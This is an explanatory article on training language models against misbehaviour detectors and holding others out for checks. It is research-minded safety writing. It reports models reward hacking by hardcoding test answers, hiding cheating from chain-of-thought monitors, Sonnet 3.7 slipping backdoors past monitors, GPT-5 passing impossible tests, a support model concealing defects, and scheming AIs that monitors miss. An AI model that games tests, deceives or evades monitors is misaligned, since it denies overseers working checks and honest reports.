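# Training against some misbehaviour detectors while holding others out: rotation, limits on optimisation and checks with a second detector

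## What it means to train against a detector

Companies that build large language models check them for bad behaviour, such as lying, sabotage or cheating on a task, and they do much of this checking automatically. A detector is any procedure that scores a model, or something the model produced, for bad behaviour. A developer can act on the score without using it in training, by investigating the case or refusing to release the model. Training against the detector means using the score to adjust the model's weights in order to reduce whatever the detector flags.

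Some lie detectors that work on a model's internal activity already identify dishonesty very accurately. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes using their scores as a penalty in training to make the model more honest. The paper also notes that a model can learn to evade one particular detector while continuing the behaviour in a form the detector misses. The developer then has a model that behaves about as badly as before and a detector that no longer flags it.

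### Detectors in a coding task

Suppose a developer is teaching a model to program. One exercise asks for a function that counts the ways to make up a sum of money from a set of coins. It comes with one visible test, in which the answer for 10 cents and coins of 1, 5 and 10 should be 4. An honest solution works through the combinations, but a single line that returns 4 whatever the input also passes. This dishonest solution is called hardcoding. It is a simple case of reward hacking, which means earning reward in a way the designers did not intend. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* (2026) describes one such training environment, MBPP-Honeypot, where the model writes a Python function with access to the test that will score it. A penalty on long answers makes hardcoding the strategy that earns the most reward.

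With an exercise this small, the developer could run the function on other sums of money and see immediately what the model had done. Larger tasks rarely allow this check. For example, developers have no second set of inputs that would show whether a model reported its findings fairly, so they rely on detectors instead.

One kind of detector is the LLM monitor, a second language model told to look for cheating. The developer shows it the coin function and asks for a suspicion score, say from 0 to 10, which a program rescales to between 0 and 1. If the monitor sees only the finished code, it can easily spot a bare "return 4" but may miss the same 4 inside a long, complicated function. The developer can also give the monitor the chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before its answer. A model that hardcodes may have written in it that the test only covers 10 cents.

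A probe works on activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* explains the simplest kind, the linear probe, using an imaginary AI with three neurons. The researcher gets the AI to think about cats in various contexts and averages the activations to get a numerical signature for "cat". For the coding model, the developer would collect activations on solutions known to be hardcoded or honest, find the direction that best separates the two groups, and score each new solution by how far its activations lie along that direction.

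Neither probes nor language models prompted to act as monitors are better in every case. *Test your best methods on our hard CoT interp tasks* offers nine tasks in analysing chains of thought. On examples unlike those used to build the detectors, probes and simple word-frequency counts both often did better than prompted monitors. But the tasks were chosen to be ones on which a GPT-5.2 monitor falls short, so the result is weak evidence of how probes and prompted monitors compare in general.

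### The penalised reward

The coding model learns by reinforcement learning. It attempts an exercise several times, a program gives each attempt a number (the reward), and an update to the weights makes the better-scoring attempts more likely in future. To train against a detector, the developer subtracts the suspicion score from the reward:

R = R_task − λ·P

Here R_task is 1 if the code passes the visible test and 0 if it fails. P is the detector's suspicion, from 0 to 1, and λ (lambda) sets how much suspicion costs. With λ = 1, the coin exercise can turn out like this:

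| What the model did | R_task | P | R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solved the problem honestly | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hardcoded the answer, undetected | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Hardcoded the answer, detected | 1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| Tried honestly and failed | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The penalty removes nearly all the reward for obvious cheating, as the developer hoped, but disguised cheating still earns exactly the same reward as honest work, as the top two rows show.

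A hardcoded answer can also earn more than an honest attempt without being perfectly disguised. Suppose an honest attempt passes with probability s and raises no suspicion. It earns s on average, while a hardcoded answer earns 1 − λP, so hardcoding earns more whenever P is below (1 − s)/λ. If the model can solve 60% of problems honestly and λ is 1, that threshold is 0.4. Doubling λ lowers it to 0.2, and a more capable model lowers it too. False alarms raise the threshold because they reduce the reward for honest work. With λ at 1, an honest solution that passes but happens to look odd, with P = 0.3, earns 0.7, which is less than a hardcoded answer with a lower suspicion score.

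What the model learns also depends on which kinds of attempt it makes. Take ten attempts: two honest successes, one disguised hardcoded answer, six obvious ones and one honest failure, scored as in the table. The average reward is 0.33. Many training methods compare each attempt with that average, so the honest successes and the disguised fake each score 0.67 above it and become more likely by the same amount, while the obvious fakes score 0.28 below it and become less likely. Two thirds of the reinforcement therefore goes to honest work. On a problem that the model cannot yet solve, there would be no honest successes, and only the disguised fake would be reinforced.

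This can happen even if the model has no way to study the detector. In *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability research at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two ways of using a probe. A developer can add the probe's score to the loss, the quantity that training minimises, and differentiate through the probe to compute which changes to the activations would lower the score. Or the developer can add the score to the reward, as in the formula above, so that the model gets no gradient through the probe. Nanda finds this less direct method less worrying, but says it could still break the probe. There is reason for caution, because models have learned to fool chain-of-thought monitors, which also affect training only through the reward.

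### Goodhart's law

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the general principle that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once people make it a target. A detector may likewise become unreliable once developers train a model against it.

The coin exercise shows why. Before the penalty is added, nothing in training favours disguise, so most hardcoded functions look hardcoded and a high suspicion score usually means the model cheated. The developer measures the detector's accuracy on this kind of code and finds it satisfactory. Once the penalty is added, training explores other code the model could write and rewards the unusual cases in which the model cheats but the score stays low. As these cases become more common, the developer is left with an accuracy figure for code the model no longer writes.

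Repeating this process makes the problem worse. *Don't you mean the most conditionally forbidden technique* compares it to natural selection. The detector removes the bad behaviour it catches, further training for capability produces new bad behaviour, and over many rounds the variants the detector misses survive. The comparison assumes that new bad behaviour keeps appearing. A model that has settled into solving problems honestly would produce less of it, and experiments would have to show how often training ends that way. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* (2026) recounts OpenAI's demonstration that the bad outcome does occur, in which a coding model went on cheating but no longer made it obvious in its chain of thought.

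### The dispute over whether to do it at all

Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in 2022, before these experiments, as point 27 of MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, his list of reasons to expect that advanced AI will be lethal. He wrote that optimising against a detector of unaligned thoughts partly optimises for more aligned thoughts and partly for unaligned thoughts that are harder to detect.

*The Most Forbidden Technique* (Mowshowitz, 2025) turns this worry into a rule. An AI produces a final output X by some method M, and people analyse M with a technique T to learn what the AI is doing. The rule is to train only on X, never on M or T, because people rely on T to find out that the model is misbehaving. In the coding example, X is the finished function, M is the reasoning and activations that produced it, and T is the probe or chain-of-thought monitor. The rule therefore allows penalising code that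 looks hardcoded, if the detector uses only the code. John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, objects even to training against detectors of bad output, because it rewards bad behaviour that looks good and makes the remaining problems harder to find.

Nanda rejects the line that Mowshowitz draws. He argues that all training applies pressure to some proxy for the behaviour developers want. He sees no reason in principle to allow pressure on behaviour but forbid pressure on internals, and thinks that which proxies are safe depends on empirical facts nobody yet knows. He was writing amid criticism of Goodfire, an interpretability company. *Intentional design* sets out the company's programme of using interpretability tools to see what a model would learn from a piece of data and then intervening on what it does learn.

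Nanda also argues that training usually takes the path of least resistance. If the model can do well only by breaking the detector, the detector has to be very robust. But if the model can also get high reward honestly, breaking the detector only has to be harder than getting the reward honestly, which he calls a much lower bar. This matches the arithmetic above, where the result depended on how often the model could solve the problem honestly. In *The future of aligning deep learning systems will probably look like "training on interp"* (2026), a contributor who writes as williawa agrees with Yudkowsky's statement but notes that it leaves the proportions open. One method might remove a great deal of misbehaviour while reducing interpretability only slightly, and another might do the reverse.

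Steven Byrnes (2026), in *In (highly contingent!) defense of interpretability-in-the-loop ML training*, agrees with Yudkowsky and Mowshowitz about language models and calls their argument "100% right". He defends an exception for learners that, unlike today's language models, store beliefs and desires separately, as he thinks the brain does. In such a learner, the detector's output would update only the desires, while the beliefs that the detector examines would keep learning from prediction errors.

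Bronson Schoen raised the strongest objection to Nanda's position in a comment on Nanda's post. He argued that a developer who trains on behaviour can still check the chain of thought and then the internals, but one who trains directly on internals has nothing further to check once the bad behaviour vanishes. The training may only have obscured the internals. Schoen added that laboratories tend to assume a method is harmless until someone proves otherwise, which he thinks puts the burden of proof on the wrong side. Nanda answered that "internals" covers many techniques. If linear probes stop working, non-linear ones might still work, and if a probe for one concept fails, a probe for another may not. He also doubts that interpretability is good enough yet to serve as a final test, and says he knows of no lie detector he would trust.

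By this point the two sides agree more than their slogans suggest. Both want a detector that still works after training. They disagree about how different it must be from the detector the model was trained against, and about who should have to show that it is different enough.

### Three compromises

Developers can combine three compromises between banning training against detectors and training freely against all of them. The first is to train against some detectors and hold others out, using the held-out ones only to check the result. The second is to set an optimisation budget, a limit fixed in advance on how much any one detector may shape the model. This limit can be measured, for example, in training steps, in the size of λ or in how far the model may drift from its starting point. The third is second-detector validation, in which the developer accepts or rejects the trained model based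 on the output of a detector that wasn't used to train it. Matt MacDermott has given a Bayesian argument for using detectors this way.

All three need a detector that remains trustworthy after training. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster and former OpenAI researcher, thinks developers can make a decent case that a model has not learned to fool a held-out test only if they never train on that test or on "anything remotely similar to it either". He considers the chain of thought the best candidate for such a test. *The most forbidden technique is not always forbidden* adopts his demand as the real red line, in place of a ban on using internals, but concedes that "remotely similar" is hard to define. Two detectors may share blind spots from the start, or they may start with different ones and still both get worse when a model is trained against one of them.

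Developers can also break the rule without meaning to. Anthropic has accidentally trained against its models' chains of thought more than once. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* warns that there are many ways to put pressure on a property that a company meant to hold out, and that the company's evaluations can then badly mislead it. OpenAI found a similar fault in some of its runs, where the models that graded transcripts for reward could see the chain of thought. OpenAI argued that this had not harmed its monitoring, and *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”*, also from Redwood Research, mostly agreed with OpenAI's analysis.

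## Choosing which detectors to train on and which to hold out

A developer with several detectors has to decide before training starts which to keep as checks. In March 2025 Matt MacDermott made a Bayesian argument for keeping detectors of misalignment, meaning aims the developers did not intend, out of training altogether. He pointed out that a developer who finds a misaligned model can throw it away and train another one differently, whereas some people hold that the only options are to pause AI development, which is unlikely to happen, or to train against the detector, which is unlikely to work.

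### Discarding the models that fail

Suppose a developer has a long list of training ideas, of which 10% produce an aligned model and 90% a misaligned one. A test gives the right answer 90% of the time on both kinds of model. The test is also easy to game, because any misaligned model that fails it could pass with slightly different weights while still misaligned.

The developer picks an idea at random, trains a model, runs the test only at the end and discards the model if it fails. Out of 100 models trained this way, 10 are aligned and 90 are misaligned. Nine from each group pass, so a model that passes has a 50% chance of being aligned. Since only 18 in 100 pass, the developer needs about 5.6 runs on average to get a model that passes.

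If the developer instead penalises failing the test during training, MacDermott expects the chance to stay at about 10%. Training would turn the misaligned models that fail into nearly identical models that pass, so the developer would learn nothing from a pass. The 50% figure follows from the assumptions by Bayes' rule, but MacDermott acknowledges that the 10% figure is a guess about which path training takes.

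He illustrates the difference with two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. Alice stops strangers and asks them to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it probably speaks French. Bob puts up a poster announcing the prize and the sentence, so the first passer-by looks up the translation and collects the money. They use the same test, but Bob's candidates can adapt to it.

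The starting figures may be too generous. If only 1% of ideas work and aligned models are just twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a model that passes has only a 2% chance of being aligned. MacDermott accepts this and suggests combining several decent detectors, provided they are independent. If a model passed seven detectors, each passed by 90% of aligned models and 45% of misaligned ones, its chance of being aligned would rise to 56%. But fewer than 1% of models would pass all seven, so the developer would need about 118 runs on average to get one that did.

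### When training on the detector pays

A reply to MacDermott starts from the same rule and reaches a less definite conclusion. In odds form, Bayes' rule is

P(aligned | pass) / P(misaligned | pass) = [P(pass | aligned) / P(pass | misaligned)] × [P(aligned) / P(misaligned)]

The first bracket, the likelihood ratio, measures how strongly a pass indicates that the model is aligned. The second, the base odds, is the odds before any testing that a run produces an aligned model. Training on a detector usually lowers the likelihood ratio, but it may also raise the base odds, a possibility MacDermott's comparison leaves out.

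Suppose training on the detector raises the share of aligned models from 10% to 30%, but also raises the share of misaligned models that pass from 10% to 30%. Aligned models still pass 90% of the time. The likelihood ratio falls from 9 to 3, but the base odds rise from 1:9 to 3:7. The probability that a passing model is aligned therefore rises slightly, from 50% to 56%, and the developer needs only about 2.1 runs on average to get a passing model.

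Training stops paying, in the sense of giving a worse model after the test, when the likelihood ratio falls by more than the base odds rise. Here the base odds rise by a factor of 3.9, so misaligned models can pass up to 38.6% of the time before the developer would have done better to hold the detector out. The limit depends heavily on how much good the training does:

| Aligned share after training on the detector | Pass rate of misaligned models at which training stops paying | Runs needed at that pass rate |
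|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 5.6 |
| 20% | 22.5% | 2.8 |
| 30% | 38.6% | 1.9 |
| 50% | 90% | 1.1 |

In the last row, aligned and misaligned models pass equally often, so the test has become worthless, but the developer loses nothing by this because half the models are aligned anyway. If misaligned models passed more often than aligned ones, which is also possible, the developer would do better to take the first model that comes out of training than to select by the test.

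This depends on whether training raises the base rate, which the reply supports with arguments but no measurements. One argument is that a weak model early in training may be unable to fake a test that a finished model fakes easily. If values also tend to persist once acquired, early pressure could produce good values that last, even though the same test is useless by the end of training. A poor detector can have the opposite effect. For example, if training penalises a model for admitting mistakes, an honest model that makes a few small ones is penalised more than a dishonest model that never admits any.

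The reply also questions how much follows from the near twins. Training does not automatically turn a failing model into the similar one that passes, because the rest of the training objective may favour either. If it strongly favours the failing model, a small penalty for failing changes little. The danger is greatest when it favours neither, since even a light penalty then determines which model training produces.

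### Schemers the monitor misses

Another Bayesian model of the decision concerns scheming, in which an AI pretends to share its developers' aims while pursuing its own. It divides the AIs that training might produce into aligned AIs, weak schemers that the monitor catches and strong schemers that the monitor misses. In the worked example, 30% are aligned, 60% are weak schemers and 10% are strong schemers.

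Suppose that training against the monitor eliminates the weak schemers and has no other effect. Only the aligned models and strong schemers remain, which together made up 40% of the original probability. The chance of an aligned model therefore rises from 30% to 75%, and the chance of a strong schemer rises from 10% to 25%. This is a worse result for a developer who cares mostly about avoiding strong schemers.

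This could change if training generalises, making the model honest in cases the monitor never flagged. The model measures that with a coefficient R, which is the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers after training, divided by the same ratio without training. If training only eliminates weak schemers, R is 1. For the chance of a strong schemer not to rise, R has to satisfy

R ≥ 1 + P(weak schemer) / P(aligned)

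In the example, that comes to 3. Only aligned models and strong schemers remain after training, so keeping strong schemers at 10% means having 90% aligned models, which raises the ratio of aligned models to strong schemers from 3 to 9. All the probability that belonged to weak schemers therefore has to go to aligned models. If it all went to strong schemers instead, as MacDermott fears with an easily gamed test, R would be 1/7.

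That condition is very demanding, and whether it is appropriate depends on what the developer would otherwise do. It compares training with leaving the weak schemers as they are, which makes sense if the developer would refuse to release a schemer that the monitor had caught. If the developer would instead restart training until the monitor finds nothing, independent restarts also eliminate weak schemers and leave the ratio of the other two groups unchanged, as a commenter observed. The model that passes is then a strong schemer 25% of the time, the same as when R is 1. Training is therefore safer than restarting whenever R is above 1, and it also avoids the 2.5 runs that restarting takes on average.

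Under the formula, the more often the monitor catches a weak schemer, the better training has to generalise to be worth the risk. This is true even though more examples of bad behaviour normally make better training data, because the probability in the formula is about how often a training run or checkpoint (a saved version of a model) turns out to be a weak schemer. A thousand flagged transcripts from a single checkpoint may simply be useful data, but flagged transcripts from many different checkpoints suggest that the process often produces schemers, some of which training could push into hiding.

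Developers can try to estimate R by building several detectors that they expect to fail for different reasons, training against some and testing with the others. So they need held-out detectors even to find out whether training on the rest is a good idea. The estimate could still be wrong for situations that none of the detectors cover.

### Training ideas that fail together

MacDermott's 50% and the figures for restarting both rest on the assumption that each run has the same chance of success, however many earlier runs have failed. Commenters dispute this. One expects that either alignment is easy and many ideas work, or it is hard and almost none do. Another notes that the ideas come from one community whose members talk to each other, and that successive runs may differ only in a few settings. If they are right, each failure should lower the developer's confidence in the remaining ideas.

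The effect on MacDermott's result can be large. Suppose there is a one-in-eight chance that alignment is easy, in which case 80% of ideas work, and otherwise none do. The average is still 10%, and the test is as accurate as before. If the first model passes, it is still aligned with probability 50%. But the probability falls quickly when failures come first:

| Failed runs before the first pass | Chance that the passing model is aligned |
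|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 1 | 23% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 3 | 2% |

A developer who keeps producing models until one passes the test ends up with an aligned model only 12% of the time. If alignment is hard, every model is misaligned, so any model that passes does so because of a test error. In a less extreme example, where the chance of success is equally likely to be 18% or 2%, the same procedure gives an aligned model 41% of the time.

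A developer relying on a held-out detector should therefore decide in advance how many failures will end the search. After that many failures, a pass is only weak evidence that the model behaves well, and the developer should work out why the models keep failing. The reply to MacDermott recommends something similar for a different reason. It proposes using good detectors on throwaway runs to learn which training ideas are bad, and argues that this always beats drawing ideas at random until one passes. But choosing the next idea by the detector's results also lets the detector influence training, though much less directly than a penalty does.

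### Training on strong and varied detectors

*Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* tentatively argues for training against more detectors. Any one detector misses many kinds of bad behaviour, but far fewer kinds get past all of several detectors that work differently. If those few are hard for the model to find, behaving well may be the easiest way to pass every detector.

The most direct evidence comes from an Anthropic experiment that the post describes. Researchers trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert backdoors, hidden flaws that an attacker could exploit, into code without alerting a monitor. The model used its reasoning to devise subtler backdoors when the monitor saw only the code, and to argue that the backdoor was harmless when the monitor also read the reasoning. When the researchers trained it against both monitors together, it could no longer use its reasoning to get more backdoors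 through without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning.

The experiment deliberately rewarded backdoors, so the model's failure is stronger evidence than if the model had had no reason to cheat. But it tested only Sonnet 3.7, a model from early 2025, and more capable models may find strategies that Sonnet 3.7 did not.

In a comment also cited in the post, Josh Levy applies the same idea to OpenAI's experiment in which a coding model learned to hide its cheating. The monitor read the model's reasoning but did not see its tool calls or code edits, so the model could satisfy the monitor by leaving its intentions out of the reasoning while continuing to cheat. Levy suggests that if the monitor had seen the actions as well, solving the problem honestly might have been easier than disguising both. This is plausible, but OpenAI did not run that experiment. It left the actions out to study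 pressure on the reasoning alone.

The post favours choosing detectors so that the easiest ways around any detector used in training would be caught by another detector used in training and by several held-out ones. It says that training against every detector might also be fine if there is enough variety among them, but the developer would then have no good way to find out whether it had worked. The post is more favourable to training away careless work and reward hacking than to training away scheming, and says that a developer who catches a model scheming should probably just not deploy it.

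### How strong the detector is

A detector's strength matters in both roles, but in different ways. FAR.AI, a research organisation, trained chat models against lie detectors that read their activations, in a setting where human labellers preferred lies that went undetected. According to the summary in *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?*, models trained by reinforcement learning against detectors that caught fewer than about 70% of lies learned to evade them and lied more than 85% of the time. With detectors that caught more than about 80%, they lied less than 25% of the time. The exact thresholds are probably specific to that setting, but the pattern fits the arithmetic of the penalised reward, since cheating still raises the expected reward when the detector often misses it.

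A weak detector is therefore a poor choice for training, though it can still add something as a check. A strong detector is harder to assign because the developer wants it for both training and checking. Suppose MacDermott's test is the strong detector, and 90% of aligned models and 50% of misaligned models pass the weak one. If the developer holds out both and their errors are independent, a model that passes both is aligned with probability 64%, and getting one takes about 7.9 runs on average. If the developer instead trains on the strong detector, which raises the aligned share to 30%, and checks with only the weak one, a model that passes is aligned with probability 44%, and getting one takes about 1.6 runs. Training on the strong detector would have to raise the aligned share to 50% to match the 64%.

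This calculation also makes training look better than it is, because it assumes that the weak detector works as well after training as before. Experiments on feedback spillover show that this assumption doesn't always hold.

Developers can also use a detector in training without penalising what it flags. *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* (Hu, Ward and colleagues, 2026) proposes GRAFT, which confines what the model learns from flagged attempts to a designated set of parameters that the developer removes after training. Removing them could also prevent hacks that the monitor could not detect. That would make imperfect detectors much more useful in training, but Hu and colleagues have tried GRAFT only on small models with simple monitors. Because the monitor's outputs still determine which weights change, a developer using GRAFT would need another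 detector to check the result.

### How much the detectors resemble each other

A held-out detector helps only if it catches bad behaviour that the trained-against detectors miss. If it misses the same behaviour, the model will wrongly pass its check too. So the developer should look at how each detector works and what input it uses, and not assume that two detectors are different because different people built them.

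Another model from the same company may be a poor second detector. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra monitored records of GPT-6 Astra committing violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full chain of thought. The institute warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. The result is consistent with that but does not establish it, because OpenAI's documentation gives neither the number of records nor a reason why the monitor got worse. It does show that giving a detector more to read does not always improve it.

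A developer can sometimes train on one detector and hold out a similar one. Neel Nanda thinks a developer who trains against a frozen probe, which isn't updated during training, can probably train a new probe afterwards and use it as a check. He worries more about retraining the probe every hundred steps or so, since that could teach the model to represent things in ways no probe can read. But a new probe is much more similar to the old one than a chain-of-thought monitor would be, and Daniel Kokotajlo's demand that developers never train on anything remotely similar to the held-out test would probably rule out this check.

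Bronson Schoen's argument suggests dividing detectors by what they read, training against those that read the model's behaviour and holding out those that read its reasoning and activations. The opposite division may also work in some cases. In Anthropic's backdoor experiment, training against only the reasoning monitor seems to have left the monitor that read the finished code useful as a check.

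OpenAI's stated policy is to train on behaviour and hold out the chain of thought. After the experiment with the coding model, OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025) recommended against strong optimisation pressure on chains of thought. If a company wants to show users reasoning that complies with its policies, OpenAI suggests having a separate model summarise or clean up the chain of thought, so that the original can still be used for monitoring.

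OpenAI went further in September 2026 with *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which proposes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally these documents would be safety cases, the structured, evidence-based arguments about risk that industries such as aviation use, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that, under the guidelines, graders (the automated systems whose scores feed into the reward) should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that models do not learn to evade chain-of-thought monitoring. Under the same guidelines, however, developers should tune graders to penalise models that try to exploit their test environments.

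These early guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express notes that they do not cover deployment. OpenAI has not always kept the separation they describe. For example, it accidentally graded chains of thought.

Even perfect separation would not guarantee that the held-out detector keeps working. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that better pretraining and some architecture changes improve models' ability to reason without a chain of thought, while reinforcement learning and training on model-written text can increase their control over what they write in it. OpenAI calls these abilities imperfect proxies for how well a monitor can use the chain of thought, but takes them together to mean that models will become harder to monitor as they become more capable. A developer therefore has to keep measuring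 a held-out detector even if nobody trains on it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that the company evaluates monitorability during training and before deployment.

Developers may be able to repair some of the damage without training on a monitor. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Bakker and Anwar, 2026) proposes rewarding chains of thought for being informative about the model's own output. This objective uses no monitor and no labels of good or bad behaviour, so all the monitors can stay held out. The method was tested on three models whose reasoning had become harder to monitor, one of them through training against a monitor, and it improved monitoring in all three. However, it does put optimisation pressure on the chain of thought, and the developer would still have to check that the reasoning reveals more about bad behaviour in particular.

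### What it costs to discard a run

Holding out a detector costs more when replacement models are more expensive to train. In the reply to MacDermott, each training run costs a hypothetical $10 billion. The 5.6 runs needed in his example with the detector held out would therefore cost $56 billion. Training on the detector raises the aligned share to 30%, which reduces this to 2.1 runs, or $21 billion. A developer can save money by going back to an earlier checkpoint instead of starting again, but the new model then shares most of its training history with the one that failed and is more likely to fail in the same way.

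Suppose a developer can do at most three independent runs. With the detector held out, the developer accepts an aligned model 22% of the time and a misaligned one 22% of the time, and no model passes in the remaining 55%. With the detector in training, the figures are 48%, 38% and 14%. Training on the detector more than doubles the chance of accepting an aligned model, but it also considerably raises the chance of accepting a misaligned one.

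Holding out the detector is the safer choice here only if the developer is prepared to release no model at all. A company under pressure to release something might put out its last model even though it failed the test. The released model would then be aligned 23% of the time if the detector was held out and 49% of the time if it was used in training. A developer who would release a failed model anyway loses most of the benefit of holding out the detector, and on these figures would do better to train on it.

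## Measuring concealment against what the model actually did

A detector usually flags fewer attempts after developers train a model against it, but the number of flags can be the same whether the model has stopped cheating or only learned to disguise it.

Suppose the coding model makes 1,000 attempts before the developer adds the penalty and 1,000 afterwards, and the developer somehow knows which ones were hacks:

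| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Hacks | 400 | 300 |
| Recall (share of hacks flagged) | 95% | 10% |
| False positive rate (share of honest attempts flagged) | 2% | 2% |
| Hacks flagged | 380 | 30 |
| Honest attempts flagged | 12 | 14 |
| Total flags | 392 | 44 |
| Hacks missed | 20 | 270 |

After training, flags fall by 89%, but hacking falls by only a quarter. The share of hacks among attempts the detector does not flag rises from 3% to 28%.

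A developer who saw only the flags could not work this out. If h is the share of attempts that are hacks, r the recall and f the false positive rate, the share of attempts flagged is

F = r·h + f·(1 − h)

This is one equation with three unknowns. Even if the developer knows that f is still 2%, they would expect 44 flags whether there were 26 hacks at 95% recall, 300 at 10% or 800 at 5%.

Recall can also fall without any concealment. If 380 of the original 400 hacks were obvious and 20 were subtle, and training eliminated all the obvious ones, recall would drop from 95% to zero. No hack would have become harder to see, and the detector would still miss the same 20. In the table, missed hacks rise from 20 to 270, which the removal of obvious hacks cannot explain. The developer therefore needs to count missed hacks, which requires ground-truth labels, meaning records of what the model did that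 do not depend on any detector under study.

### Hidden tests and known loopholes

For code, the labels can come from a test that the model never sees. In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) gave a model short Python exercises, each with two visible tests and one hidden test. The reward depended only on the visible tests, and a solution that passed those but failed the hidden one counted as a hack. For example, in a coin exercise where the correct answer for 5 cents is 2, a hidden test with that input would expose a function that always returns 4.

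This rule produces both false positives and false negatives. A function with an honest bug when the amount is zero would count as a hack if the hidden test used zero. A function that hardcodes a table of common amounts might pass the hidden test by luck. Adding hidden tests makes lucky passes rarer but also counts more honest bugs as hacks. No such test would detect a function that returns the right answers while also copying the user's passwords.

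*EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compared human review of coding agents' work with held-out tests, LLM judges and a check for edited test files. The LLM judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and held-out tests improved detection only minimally. But the benchmark tested existing models that nobody had trained against that judge. Such training could make the judge less accurate, whereas held-out tests would still check the code by running it.

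Researchers can also build a loophole into the task. In a mathematics environment, Anwar and colleagues rewarded any negative number as if it were the correct answer, and kept only problems that a weaker model rarely solved, to encourage cheating. They knew the correct answers, so they could label every attempt exactly. Their third environment was harder to label. The model had to translate theorems into Lean, a formal language for mathematics, and earned reward if the translation compiled. A statement with no substance also compiles, and there is no easy, reliable way to check that a translation is faithful, so the labels came from an LLM judge. These labels are weaker evidence because the judge may miss the same things as an LLM monitor.

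A task can also be impossible to pass honestly. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) altered the tests in existing coding benchmarks so that they contradicted the written specification. For example, where the correct answer was 2, the altered test required 3. They told the models to follow the specification, so any pass meant that the model had violated the specification. GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks in one set built from real software repairs.

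This gave Zhong and colleagues a large collection of known cheats for testing monitors. Claude models prompted as monitors caught 86–89% of the cheats in short exercises but only 42–65% in repairs that involved several files. The monitors also flagged some attempts at the ordinary, unaltered tasks, and when the researchers read a sample of these, most turned out to be real cheating. The flag rate on ordinary tasks is therefore only an upper limit on the false positive rate. The method also leaves failed attempts to cheat unlabelled.

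Outside programming, researchers can plant a fault in a model and look for it. Bakker and Anwar used a customer-support model that had learned from synthetic documents to conceal product defects. The prompt states the defect, so a flat denial is verifiably a lie. The researchers still had to decide whether to count refusals. The model denied the defect in 56% of cases and refused to answer in another 27%. They counted only the denials as deceptive, and including the refusals would have raised the rate of concealment to 83%.

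### Intentions that leave no trace

Labels of this kind record what a model did, but they often cannot show why. One model that passed an impossible test wrote that it was preserving compatibility with older software, and the monitor accepted the explanation. Zhong and colleagues could not tell whether the model had made it up or misunderstood the task.

This is a serious gap for deception detectors. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers still lack the examples needed to test one, because calling an act strategic deception requires a claim about the model's beliefs and goals. They discuss a model trained to summarise loan applications for another copy of itself, which made the loan decisions. The training data rewarded favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality.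 The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically.

A researcher can measure that outcome by comparing the summaries and decisions across nationalities, but can't use the comparison to distinguish a plan to deceive the monitor from a learned habit of harsher wording, because the summaries would look the same. Smith and colleagues think a habit is more likely in such a narrow environment, but say that confirming it would take further investigation.

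Some researchers take their labels from the chain of thought, since a model that writes down its intention to deceive has left fairly clear evidence. Smith and colleagues consider this sound for current models. But any deception the model does not write down is labelled as honesty. This makes the method useless for judging the effect of training against a chain-of-thought monitor, because a model that learns to leave its intentions out of its reasoning removes both the evidence and the label based on it. The monitor's measured recall could stay near 100% while the model concealed more and more.

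Trying to give a model an intention to deceive does not solve the problem. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to users called Alice may be carrying out a conditioned response, with no aim of making Alice believe anything. Training a model on documents that assert a false fact only sometimes makes the model believe it, and researchers have to judge from its behaviour whether it does. Prompted scenarios are also ambiguous. When a prompt cast Gemini 2.5 Pro as a secret service agent with a security breach to hide from the president, it wrote a scene describing its own posture and tone of voice, which suggests that it was writing fiction.

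A developer can therefore measure how well a detector catches lies and sabotage that have a checkable result. The developer can only assume that the detector would also catch a scheming model that has not yet done anything checkable.

### Recall, AUROC and d′

Most detectors give a score, and the developer picks a threshold above which an attempt counts as flagged. A lower threshold catches more hacks but also flags more honest work, so recall means little without the false positive rate. Developers often set the threshold to flag a fixed share of honest attempts, such as 2%, and report recall at that threshold. This is close to what a developer wants to know, but the result depends heavily on the few honest attempts with the highest scores, which would be just two attempts in a labelled set of 100 honest ones.

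AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a random hack gets a higher score than a random honest attempt, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. But it averages over all thresholds, including those that flag half of all honest work, which no developer would use.

The third measure, d′ (d-prime), is the gap between the average scores of hacks and honest attempts, in standard deviations:

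d′ = (μ_hack − μ_honest) / σ

If both sets of scores follow normal distributions with the same standard deviation σ, d′ determines the other two measures. The difference between a random hack's score and a random honest attempt's score is then also normal, with mean μ_hack − μ_honest and standard deviation σ√2. AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive, which gives

AUROC = Φ(d′/√2)

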